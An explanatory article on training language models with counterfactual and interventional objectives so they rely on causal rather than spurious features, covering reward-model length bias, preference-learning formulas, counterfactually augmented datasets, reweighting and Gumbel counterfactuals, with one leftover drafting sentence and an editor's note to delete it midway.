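# Training language models with counterfactual and interventional objectives to separate causal from spurious features

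## What makes a feature of text spurious, and why does fine-tuning learn it?

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large, general body of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. The purpose may be narrow, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, or broad, such as answering questions in the way human raters prefer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the answers in the dataset, regardless of which properties of the text produce the match. Some of these properties determine the right answer, while others only occur alongside it in that dataset. Counterfactual and interventional training objectives are meant to make a model depend on the first kind and ignore the second, mostly by changing one property at a time, in the text or inside the model, and training the model on the output that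 should result.

Length is the standard example of a spurious feature. A reward model scores responses; developers train it on human or AI preferences, then use its scores to train another model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when the lengths were similar, but chose it at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for long answers, erred in the opposite direction and could score a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

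The length difference in preference data can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses raters chose were, on average, slightly but consistently longer than the ones they rejected.

### Causes, correlations and interventions

A causal feature is a property of the input or response that determines the correct label or true quality. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In the mathematics problems, the reasoning is a causal feature and the word count is a spurious one. The difference matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, because the spurious feature's correlation with the label can then weaken or reverse.

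*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a simple causal diagram. A research centre trains a classifier to diagnose patients from their records at several hospitals. One arrow runs from the true diagnosis *Y* to the text of the record *X*, because physicians write about what they find. Another runs from the hospital *Z* to *X*, because each hospital has its own style and boilerplate. A dotted line joins *Y* and *Z* because some hospitals see more of the condition than others, though the hospital does not cause it. A classifier that relies on formatting markers will do well on these records and worse at a new hospital.

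An intervention, written do(*Z* = *z*), sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the data-generating process unchanged. The counterfactual record *X*(*z*) is the text that the same patient, with the same diagnosis, would have had at hospital *z*. Nobody can observe this text, so any counterfactual example in a training set is an attempt to write it. Counterfactual invariance requires the classifier *f* to give the same output for all such versions, so that *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for every pair of hospitals *z* and *z′*.

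A feature's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether it is spurious, as a toy grammar in Eisenstein (2022), *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows. The grammar produces sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". It generates praised pizza and criticised sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and criticised pizza and praised sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. A sentence that contains the word "pizza" is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.8 that is 90%, even though swapping the dish would never change whether a sentence is positive. Where diners prefer sushi and α = −0.8, the rule "pizza means positive" is right 10% of the time.

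A feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. For example, if half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "isn't" nor "great" correlates with the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the task.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

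Suppose that half the responses in a dataset are thorough and long, and the other half are short and not thorough. Raters approve 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones. In one causal model of this dataset, length causes approval because raters like long text. In another, thoroughness causes both length and approval, and neither of those affects the other. Both models imply the same joint distribution of length and approval, but they predict different results if someone pads every short response with filler. Overall approval would rise from 50% to 80% under the first model and stay at 50% under the second.

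Fine-tuning minimises an average loss over the data,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a text, *y* for its label, *P* for their joint distribution and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong output. Only *P* enters the formula. Two causal models with the same *P* give the same loss at every θ, hence the same gradient, and training from the same starting point on the same examples ends in the same fine-tuned model. A larger sample only estimates *P* more precisely.

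This is an instance of a general result. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost all causal models (all but a set of measure zero), observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) state the consequence for language models: if causal and merely associational reasoning produce the same output, neither the next-token loss nor a reward for correct answers separates them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about preference data in *Reward Bias Substitution*, noting that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, however large the sample.

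The missing information has to come from interventions or from assumptions. Assumptions can do a good deal. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that restrictions on the form of the functions linking two variables can reveal which one causes the other. For preference data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list three conditions that together give observed preferences a causal reading:

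- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make if assigned that prompt and pair of responses.
- No hidden factor affects both which texts a rater sees and what she prefers.
- Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Common ways of collecting data violate the condition on hidden factors. For example, when users write their own prompts, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like technical answers, so a reward model may overestimate how much other users like jargon.

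The example of the long, thorough responses completely fails the condition on combinations. Real features usually overlap only in part, and the severity of the problem varies with the overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this on UltraFeedback, a set of scored responses. They defined a true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two correlated in the training data. On test data with the same correlation, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On test data where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, so the gap between the two tests grew from 4.8 to 9.8 percentage points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, well within the range they tested. Both features were causal, so the experiment shows a model giving them the wrong relative weights, which is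 a milder error than giving weight to an irrelevant feature.

A logistic classifier that scores a text by a weighted sum of its features shows why a predictive feature gains weight. If all weights start at zero and the two labels are equally common, the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to that feature's covariance with the label, so "pizza" gains weight for the same reason as "delicious". Later steps remove the weight on "pizza" only to the extent that the training data contain texts in which the two words predict different labels.

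### Two meanings of "spurious"

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit texts until a different label applied. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* defines an association as spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a direct or indirect causal path. Under this definition, whether an association is spurious depends on how the data arose. Researchers can test this by changing only the feature and checking whether the label changes.

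To apply the test to length in preference data, we can pad a response and show it to the same raters. If more of them now prefer it, length has caused the label, so the correlation is not spurious by the confounding definition. A developer who wanted a measure of quality will still call it spurious, because she thinks length *should not* have influenced the raters. She is now using "correct" to mean the label they ought to have given.

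I think of this as the commoner usage would be out of place here; the evidence comes from a survey.

[Drafting slip: delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which begins "I think of this".]

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense and not in another. For example, the height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night only because the moon drives both, but the relationship is stable and would work well enough for prediction.

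We therefore have to define quality before we can say which edits leave it unchanged. Fein and colleagues explicitly ask only that length make no difference to scores when correctness is fixed, not that scores ignore length everywhere. Length is a hard case because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, such features are partly informative about quality. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needed.

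Spurious features are also hard to define because some words affect the label without determining it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a feature by two probabilities. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature took another value; its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. "Titanic" in a film review scores low on both. "Not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, since its effect depends on the words around it. Researchers have called both words spurious. A model should be invariant to "Titanic", but one that was invariant to "not" would misread negated sentences.

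### The formulas behind preference training

Preference data consist of a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", *r* is the reward model's score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training adjusts *r* to make the observed choices probable. The probabilities depend only on differences in scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

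Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model. The best policy for that goal gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for *r* and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

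$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average 𝔼 is over the preference pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed and is usually the model before DPO, and β sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to it. The loss does not distinguish causal from spurious features, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that DPO can lower the loss by using either kind.

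### How much harm a stronger correlation does

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three training methods on data with spurious patterns planted in 10% or 90% of the examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the good responses, DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses single responses marked good or bad. The study trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets covering mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a maximum sentence length. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% of the training data containing the pattern and then with 90%.

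| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain a set word | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |
| Mathematics: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Document: correct answers contain a set word | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
| Document: correct answers contain a date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
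| Document: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| Document: every chosen response is "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 0.385 → 0.329 | 0.401 → 0.371 | 0.384 → 0.399 |

On the two remaining instruction datasets most models scored close to zero at both levels, which leaves little to compare.

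The planted words and dates are the closest thing here to a textbook spurious feature, and they had little effect, with no average in those three rows moving by more than 0.024. SFT even improved when the mathematics answers all fell in a narrow range. The drop from 0.465 to 0.108 came from a different kind of fault, training data in which the preferred response was nearly always a refusal to answer. Larger size did not prevent the drop, since the 70-billion-parameter model fell furthest, to 0.070.

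DPO looks steadier than SFT on the document tasks, but the comparison is uneven because SFT ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one pass at 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on those tasks stayed near 0.30 almost regardless of what the data contained, which may only mean that training had changed the models very little. Every condition also included planted patterns, so the effect of increasing their share from zero to 10% is unknown.

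Accuracy is an indirect measure of what a model relies on. A model that has learned to put a needless date in every answer can still answer correctly, and its score will not fall. Detecting the habit requires comparing texts that differ only in the date.

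## What does a counterfactual example teach a model?

Texts that differ in one feature can train a model as well as test it. What the model learns from them depends on which feature the editor changed and whether the correct label changed with it.

A label-flipping edit changes a causal feature and teaches a model to respond to it. For example, an editor turns "the pizza was delicious" into "the pizza was disgusting", and the label goes from positive to negative. Only the adjective differs, so a model must respond to it to fit both labels. A label-preserving edit changes a spurious feature and teaches a model to ignore it. "The sushi was delicious" is as positive as the original, so a model fits both sentences best if the dish makes no difference to its output.

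To flip a label, an editor has to know what makes a review positive but doesn't have to list the spurious features, because everything left unchanged now appears under both labels. Label-preserving edits, however, require someone to name the spurious feature in advance. They also help only when the model has to predict correct labels as well, because a classifier that calls every review positive would give the same answer whatever dish the review mentions.

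### A worked example with two features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse label-flipping edits in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The simplest case has one causal feature $x_c$ and one spurious feature $x_s$. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$x_c = y + \varepsilon_c, \qquad x_s = y + \varepsilon_s,$$

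where the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The label comes first here and generates the features, as a reviewer's opinion shapes what she writes. In the training data the two features are interchangeable. They differ only in that the relation between $x_c$ and *y* holds everywhere, while the relation between $x_s$ and *y* may change.

Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of $(y - w_c x_c - w_s x_s)^2$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

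$$w_c\,\mathbb{E}[x_c^2] + w_s\,\mathbb{E}[x_c x_s] = \mathbb{E}[x_c y],$$
$$w_c\,\mathbb{E}[x_c x_s] + w_s\,\mathbb{E}[x_s^2] = \mathbb{E}[x_s y].$$

Each squared feature averages 2, with 1 from $y^2$ and 1 from the noise. The product $x_c x_s$ averages 1, because the noise terms are independent and only $y^2$ contributes. Each feature times the label also averages 1. The equations become $2w_c + w_s = 1$ and $w_c + 2w_s = 1$, so both weights are 1/3.

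This classifier predicts the sign of $x_c + x_s$. When *y* = 1, the sum has mean 2 and variance 2, so the prediction is right with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 92%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the spurious correlation reverses, so that $x_s$ has mean −*y*, the two means cancel and accuracy is 50%.

Now we add an edited copy of every example. The edit moves the causal feature to the other class, from $x_c$ to $x_c - 2y$, changes the label to $-y$ and leaves $x_s$ alone. In the copies the causal feature still equals the label plus noise, so the average of $x_c^2$ stays at 2 and the average of $x_c$ times the label stays at 1. The product of $x_s$ and the label averages +1 in the originals and −1 in the copies, so it averages 0 overall, as does the product of $x_s$ and $x_c$. The equations for the weights become $2w_c = 1$ and $2w_s = 0$, so the weights are (1/2,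 0). Accuracy is Φ(1) ≈ 84%, regardless of how $x_s$ changes.

In training conditions, the error rate doubles from 8% to 16% because the new model no longer uses the spurious feature, which provided independent evidence about the label. Whether the new model is more accurate in deployment depends on how far the correlation weakens. If $x_s$ has mean *my* in deployment, the original model is right with probability Φ((1 + *m*)/√2), which exceeds the new model's Φ(1) only when *m* is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So the feature must lose nearly 60% of its training strength before the edits improve accuracy.

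Label-preserving copies, which move $x_s$ to $x_s - 2y$ and keep the label, produce the same equations and weights. The two methods can give different weights when there are more features. Suppose a second spurious feature behaves just like the first. Flipping $x_c$ and the label removes the weight on both spurious features, while editing only the first spurious feature leaves a weight of 1/3 on the second. Label-flipping edits have the opposite weakness. Joshi and He show that if the editors never change a causal feature, the model treats it as spurious.

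### Human editors

The best-known label-flipping dataset, from Kaushik and colleagues, preceded the theory. They asked crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One edit changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Other edits inserted a modifier such as "predictable" or put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm.

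Two workers edited each review, and the researchers kept one version at random. The resulting dataset had 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The two workers often changed different words. The share of edited positions they had in common averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. There are usually many ways to reverse a review, and any one editor shows the model only some of them.

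The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one sentence and kept the other fixed, once to fit each of the two labels that did not apply. Three other workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. This left 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Payments to workers for the whole study came to $10,778.14, at 65 cents a revision.

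The next table gives accuracy on the original test film reviews, then on their revised versions. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies. The recurrent network was trained only on film reviews from this dataset, while BERT is a language model that was already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | SVM | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
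| 1,707 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The SVM behaves much like the two-feature model. Revising a review reverses its spurious correlations, since a negative review of a horror film becomes a positive one that still contains the word "horror". An SVM trained on the original reviews therefore falls to chance accuracy on the revised ones. An SVM trained only on revised reviews does poorly on the originals, because it learns the reversed correlations. The correlations cancel only when the two sets are combined, and in the SVM trained on the combined set, words such as "horror" and "romantic" lost their predictive weight. BERT relied much less on the spurious correlations, perhaps because its earlier training had included texts in which they did not hold.

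The predicted drop in accuracy under training conditions was small here and did not occur for every model. Compared with training on an equal number of original reviews, training on the combined set lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, but raised it by 1.1 for the recurrent network.

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited words from the original training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. The SVM and the recurrent network trained on this text still classified original reviews correctly 58% and 60% of the time, respectively, while BERT did no better than chance.

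On the inference task, BERT fine-tuned on 1,670 original pairs scored 72.2% on original test pairs, 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise and 59.5% on pairs with a revised hypothesis. Adding the revised training pairs raised these scores to 73.5%, 64.6% and 69.6%. BERT fine-tuned on all 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% on revised premises, which is consistent with the shortcut remaining when more data of the same kind is added.

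One such shortcut is to ignore the premise. A recurrent network trained on only the hypotheses of 8,300 original pairs labeled 60.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. When trained on only the hypotheses from an equally large mixture of original and revised pairs, it got 44.0%. The mixture repeats the same hypothesis with different labels, depending on the premise, so the hypothesis alone is much less predictive of the label.

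Recent work on label-flipping edits has mostly replaced the human editor with a language model. The prompt in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) is almost the same as the instructions given to human editors in 2019. It asks for a minimal edit to the premise that produces a target label, with the hypothesis unchanged. In *iFlip* (2026), the model revises its edits over several rounds, and the label flipped nearly twice as often as with single-attempt methods.

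*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies a harder kind of edit. If a restaurant review praises the food and criticises the service, a valid edit must reverse one opinion without changing the other. An edit that targets the food teaches both kinds of lesson, since the label for food should change and the label for service should not. The paper also notes that the benefits of training on label-flipping edits have been inconsistent across studies.

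### Do the edited words act like causal features?

The 2019 results do not show whether the words that people edited correspond to $x_c$. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) proposed a test based on a second linear model. In this model, the causal feature produces the label, as when a text determines which label an annotator should give it, and a hidden common cause links the causal feature to a spurious one.

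If the model observes the causal feature exactly, least squares gives the spurious feature no weight. When every coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the weights on the causal and spurious features are (1, 0). Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to the causal feature changes them to (0.6, 0.2), and they approach (0, 0.5) as the noise grows without limit. A neural network receives every word of a review, but the researchers argue that imperfect representations learned from limited data have much the same effect as measurement noise, an analogy they describe as speculative.

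Replacing the causal words in the training data with random words should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on texts from other sources. Replacing the other words should do relatively little harm to performance on those texts, and may improve it. To test these predictions, the team treated the words that human editors had changed as causal and trained classifiers on film reviews with varying amounts of noise. They then tested the classifiers on other film reviews and on other kinds of text, including Yelp reviews of businesses.

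The SVM's results closely matched the prediction. Without noise, it scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp, the new domain. Replacing every edited word with noise lowered its accuracy to 76.7% on film reviews and 51.5% on Yelp, about the level of guessing. Replacing every *unedited* word lowered its accuracy on film reviews by a similar amount, to 78.0%, but raised it to 81.4% on Yelp.

BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Noise in all the edited words cut its Yelp accuracy from 83.7% to 52.3%, as predicted, but noise in all the unedited words also cut it, to 70.1%. Noise in only 10% of the unedited words did raise accuracy, to 85.4%. The comparison at full noise is uneven because unedited words make up most of a film review, so replacing all of them destroys far more text than replacing all the edited ones.

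The inference data have the opposite imbalance, because the team kept only pairs in which people had marked at least ten words as relevant. Adding noise to the marked words in these pairs lowered BERT's accuracy on a separate inference dataset from 75.6% to 53.3%, while adding noise to the remaining words lowered it to 70.8%.

To see whether an automatic method could find the causal words, the team repeated the test with words that received high attention weights in a trained network, a common way of guessing which words a model uses. The SVM scored 75.9% on Yelp with noise in those words and 74.4% with noise in the others, so the contrast had nearly disappeared. I think the SVM results are good evidence that human edits identify features that carry over to new domains, and the BERT results are weaker evidence.

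### Editing the spurious feature instead

When the spurious feature is known, an editor can change it directly. Feder, Wald and colleagues, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), do this for clinical notes. As in the earlier hospital example, writing style is the spurious feature, here because patients with certain conditions go to particular caregivers. The ideal training set would contain every patient's note in the style of each of the *K* caregivers, always with the true diagnosis. The classifier *h* would then minimise its average loss over all *N* patients and all *K* versions:

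$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)), y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is the estimated note for patient *i* in the style of caregiver *c*. If the estimates were perfect, this loss would equal, on average, the loss in a world where caregiver and diagnosis are independent. The best classifier for that world has the same error rate no matter how caregivers and diagnoses correlate, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error.

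The argument assumes that only the correlation between caregiver and diagnosis can change between hospitals, and that the note contains the medical content in a form that a classifier could in principle separate from style. Estimating the missing notes also requires strong ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded background, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written.

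The background data matter because a model can easily confuse style with content. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitates her notes may insert a false reading into another patient's record as if it were part of her style. Giving the model the patient's actual vital signs makes it less likely to invent one.

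For the clinical experiments, the team used difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They matched a patient with a similar one who had the same caregiver at the time of an earlier progress note but a different caregiver at discharge. They then represented the second patient's two notes as language-model vectors and used the difference between them to estimate what the new caregiver adds. Adding that difference to the vector for the first patient's earlier note gave the counterfactual discharge summary. This assumes that the switch would have had the same effect on both patients. Because the edit is made to a vector, it need not produce a readable text.

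A simpler remedy is to weight the existing notes by $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$, so that rare combinations count for more. This requires no invented notes and, with unlimited data, leads to the same classifier, but it needs a larger sample. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, and each of two caregivers writes 95% of the notes for a different one. In 1,000 notes, the 50 with an unusual combination get a weight of 10 each and the other 950 get about 0.53, so the 50 carry half the total weight. The average squared weight is about 5.3, which makes the 1,000 notes roughly as informative as 190 from a dataset without the correlation.

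Feder and colleagues express this as two bounds on the error. The main term for reweighting is proportional to $\sqrt{d_2/N}$, where $d_2$ measures the dependence between caregiver and diagnosis, and the corresponding term for augmentation is proportional to $\sqrt{1/N}$. (Here $d_2$ should be the average squared weight, which is 5.3 in this example; the formula printed in the paper inverts the ratio and would give 1.8.) But the bound for augmentation has an extra term for the distance between the estimated notes and the true counterfactual ones, and adding patients does not shrink this term.

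A simulation in the appendix to *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) supports this. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, augmentation beat reweighting even when the edits made, on average, only a fifth of the change they should have. With more examples, reweighting did better than augmentation with those poor edits.

The gains on real notes were moderate. Feder and colleagues trained on records from one Boston hospital and tested on records from elsewhere. They report that augmentation raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 for identifying clinical conditions. For detecting leftover demographic information in anonymised notes, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 66.9 to 71.9 on the new data, compared with 70.0 for reweighting. This score barely changed on records from the original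 hospital.

They also built a set of restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food correlated with the rating, and had GPT-4 rewrite reviews as a more concise or less concise reviewer would have written them. When the correlation changed at test time, accuracy was 0.64 without augmentation, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 with the rewritten reviews. Accuracy fell to 0.62 with unguided rewriting, in which GPT-4 imitated a randomly chosen review. The guided method produced 2,537 extra reviews and the unguided one 1,000, so the difference in quantity may explain some of the gap.

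Later work has applied label-preserving edits to other tasks. For grammatical error correction, *CoCoGEC* (2026) rewrites the context around a mistake but keeps the mistake. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit inputs when the model is in use instead of training it on edited examples. They run the model on each version of the input and average the predictions.

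Averaging works because, under causal assumptions like those of Feder and colleagues, the model's log-odds for an edited text split into two parts:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{(evidence from the content)} + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}$$

The term λ(*s*) depends only on the value *s* of the spurious feature. If every input takes the same values of *s* with the same weights, this term can no longer change which of two inputs scores higher, though the probabilities may still be too high or too low.

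Matton and colleagues tested this on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the prompt included the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned the models on data in which the opinion strongly predicted the label, then reversed that relationship in the test data. They measured the probability that a correct solution scores above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Models fine-tuned only to predict the label scored 0.077 on unedited inputs and 0.676 with averaging. Fine-tuning on balanced data, which lacked the correlation, gave 0.791. In a second task, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the misleading cue. Averaging and balanced training both reached 0.945 on this task.

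Without fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.113 on the mathematics task when the user's opinion favored a wrong answer, and averaging raised the score to 0.609. The method still requires someone to name the spurious feature and its possible values, and it runs the model once for each value.

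## How are counterfactual and contrastive examples made and checked?

For most texts, an editor can only guess at the true counterfactual. Text written by a language model is an exception, because researchers can rerun the process that produced it.

### What a true counterfactual would be

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, then samples a token, favouring those with higher scores. One way to sample is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* to define a counterfactual text. They alter the model, for example by changing its internal activations,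 and generate the text again with the same random numbers.

Suppose the model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.6 and "disgusting" 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. Adding each random number to the logarithm of the word's probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.02, so the model writes "disgusting", the word with the higher total. If an intervention raises the probability of "delicious" to 0.8 and lowers that of "disgusting" to 0.2, the same random numbers give totals of −0.02 and −0.71, and the model writes "delicious". When the original random numbers are unknown, the method draws them from the values that would have produced the observed text.

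This definition depends on how the sampling works, which we can't determine from data. Suppose a model writes "good" or "bad" with equal probability, both before and after an intervention. Depending on the sampling mechanism, a given random draw could produce the same word both times or opposite words. The word frequencies are the same either way, but the counterfactuals differ. The Gumbel method keeps the word because neither the scores nor the random numbers have changed. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the choice mainly by its long use in models of human decisions.

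Most training texts come from people, so there are no scores or random numbers to hold fixed when making a counterfactual. A rewriter has only the finished text, so it has to guess what else would have been different, and it adds habits of its own.

A true counterfactual can differ from the original in many ways. If a diner had been unhappy, they might have written a short complaint about the waiter instead of criticising the pizza. Ravfogel and colleagues found that interventions aimed at gender in a language model also altered unrelated completions. The two examples in a training pair should usually differ in only one feature.

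### Human edits, word swaps and retrieved text

The minimal edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected in 2019 could still change several things at once. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) reproduce one in *COBA*. The premise describes a woman on her phone by the ocean, and the original hypothesis, that she is talking to her boyfriend about plans for the night, is neutral. The editor changed the hypothesis to "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors", which contradicts the premise. Changing the pronoun would have been enough to create the contradiction, but the editor also removed the boyfriend and the plans.

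Word-swap rules automate the smallest edits. One method from 2021 finds words that seem to determine the sentiment and replaces them with antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. A positive review of a game begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and ends with the reviewer eager to buy the game for another console. The method changes "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", but the review is still positive.

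Retrieval gives an editor more varied material. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) trained a search model on human-edited pairs to place a text close to its label-flipped version and far from its paraphrases. The model searches millions of sentences for suitable ones, and GPT-3 then edits the original using words from them.

One original hypothesis was "My taxes are $135", which followed from its premise. GPT-3 on its own wrote "My taxes are not $135". After the search model retrieved a sentence about someone's sister spending over $2,000 on a computer, GPT-3 instead wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". This is a less certain contradiction, but it avoids adding another "not" to the kind of dataset where negation already predicts contradiction.

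Dixit and colleagues edited the same 1,700 film reviews that people had edited in 2019 and trained classifiers on the results. On SST-2, which contains short film reviews from another source, accuracy was 84.6% without edited reviews, 88.2% with human edits, 88.4% with GPT-3 alone and 90.8% with retrieval and editing. On human-edited reviews, human edits did best at 88.5%, and adding retrieval to GPT-3 made almost no difference (86.4% against 86.2%). Training on the retrieved sentences without editing them lowered accuracy on this test from 83.8% to 80.9%, so the retrieved text was useful only as material for an edit.

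*NeuroCounterfactuals* generates new sentences instead of making small edits. The method extracts the things a review mentions, such as "Dreamcast" and "PS2" in a game review, but not the words that express an opinion. A language model fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a sentence that must include the extracted terms. One version also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original, and it turned the game review into one whose writer "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

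With equal amounts of training data, this version and human edits both gave 91.9% accuracy on Amazon product reviews, compared with 91.0% for antonym swaps and 90.4% for training without counterfactuals. Howard and colleagues also dropped the required words, so that the model wrote new text with the opposite sentiment, but this worked less well on nearly every test. Looser edits can help, but the new text still needs to resemble the original.

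### Pipelines built on large language models

The language models that have largely replaced human editors also write the pairs for Crome, a method for training reward models. The 2025 pipeline in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* begins by looking for bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) that predict a label. It scores a bigram *w* for a label *l* by

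$$\log(\text{count}(w,l)) \times \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The first factor raises the score modestly for frequent bigrams, and the second is large when the bigram makes the label much more likely. In a standard inference dataset, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores 8.26. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of the time in contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. An older measure that multiplies by the raw count ranks "in the" first.

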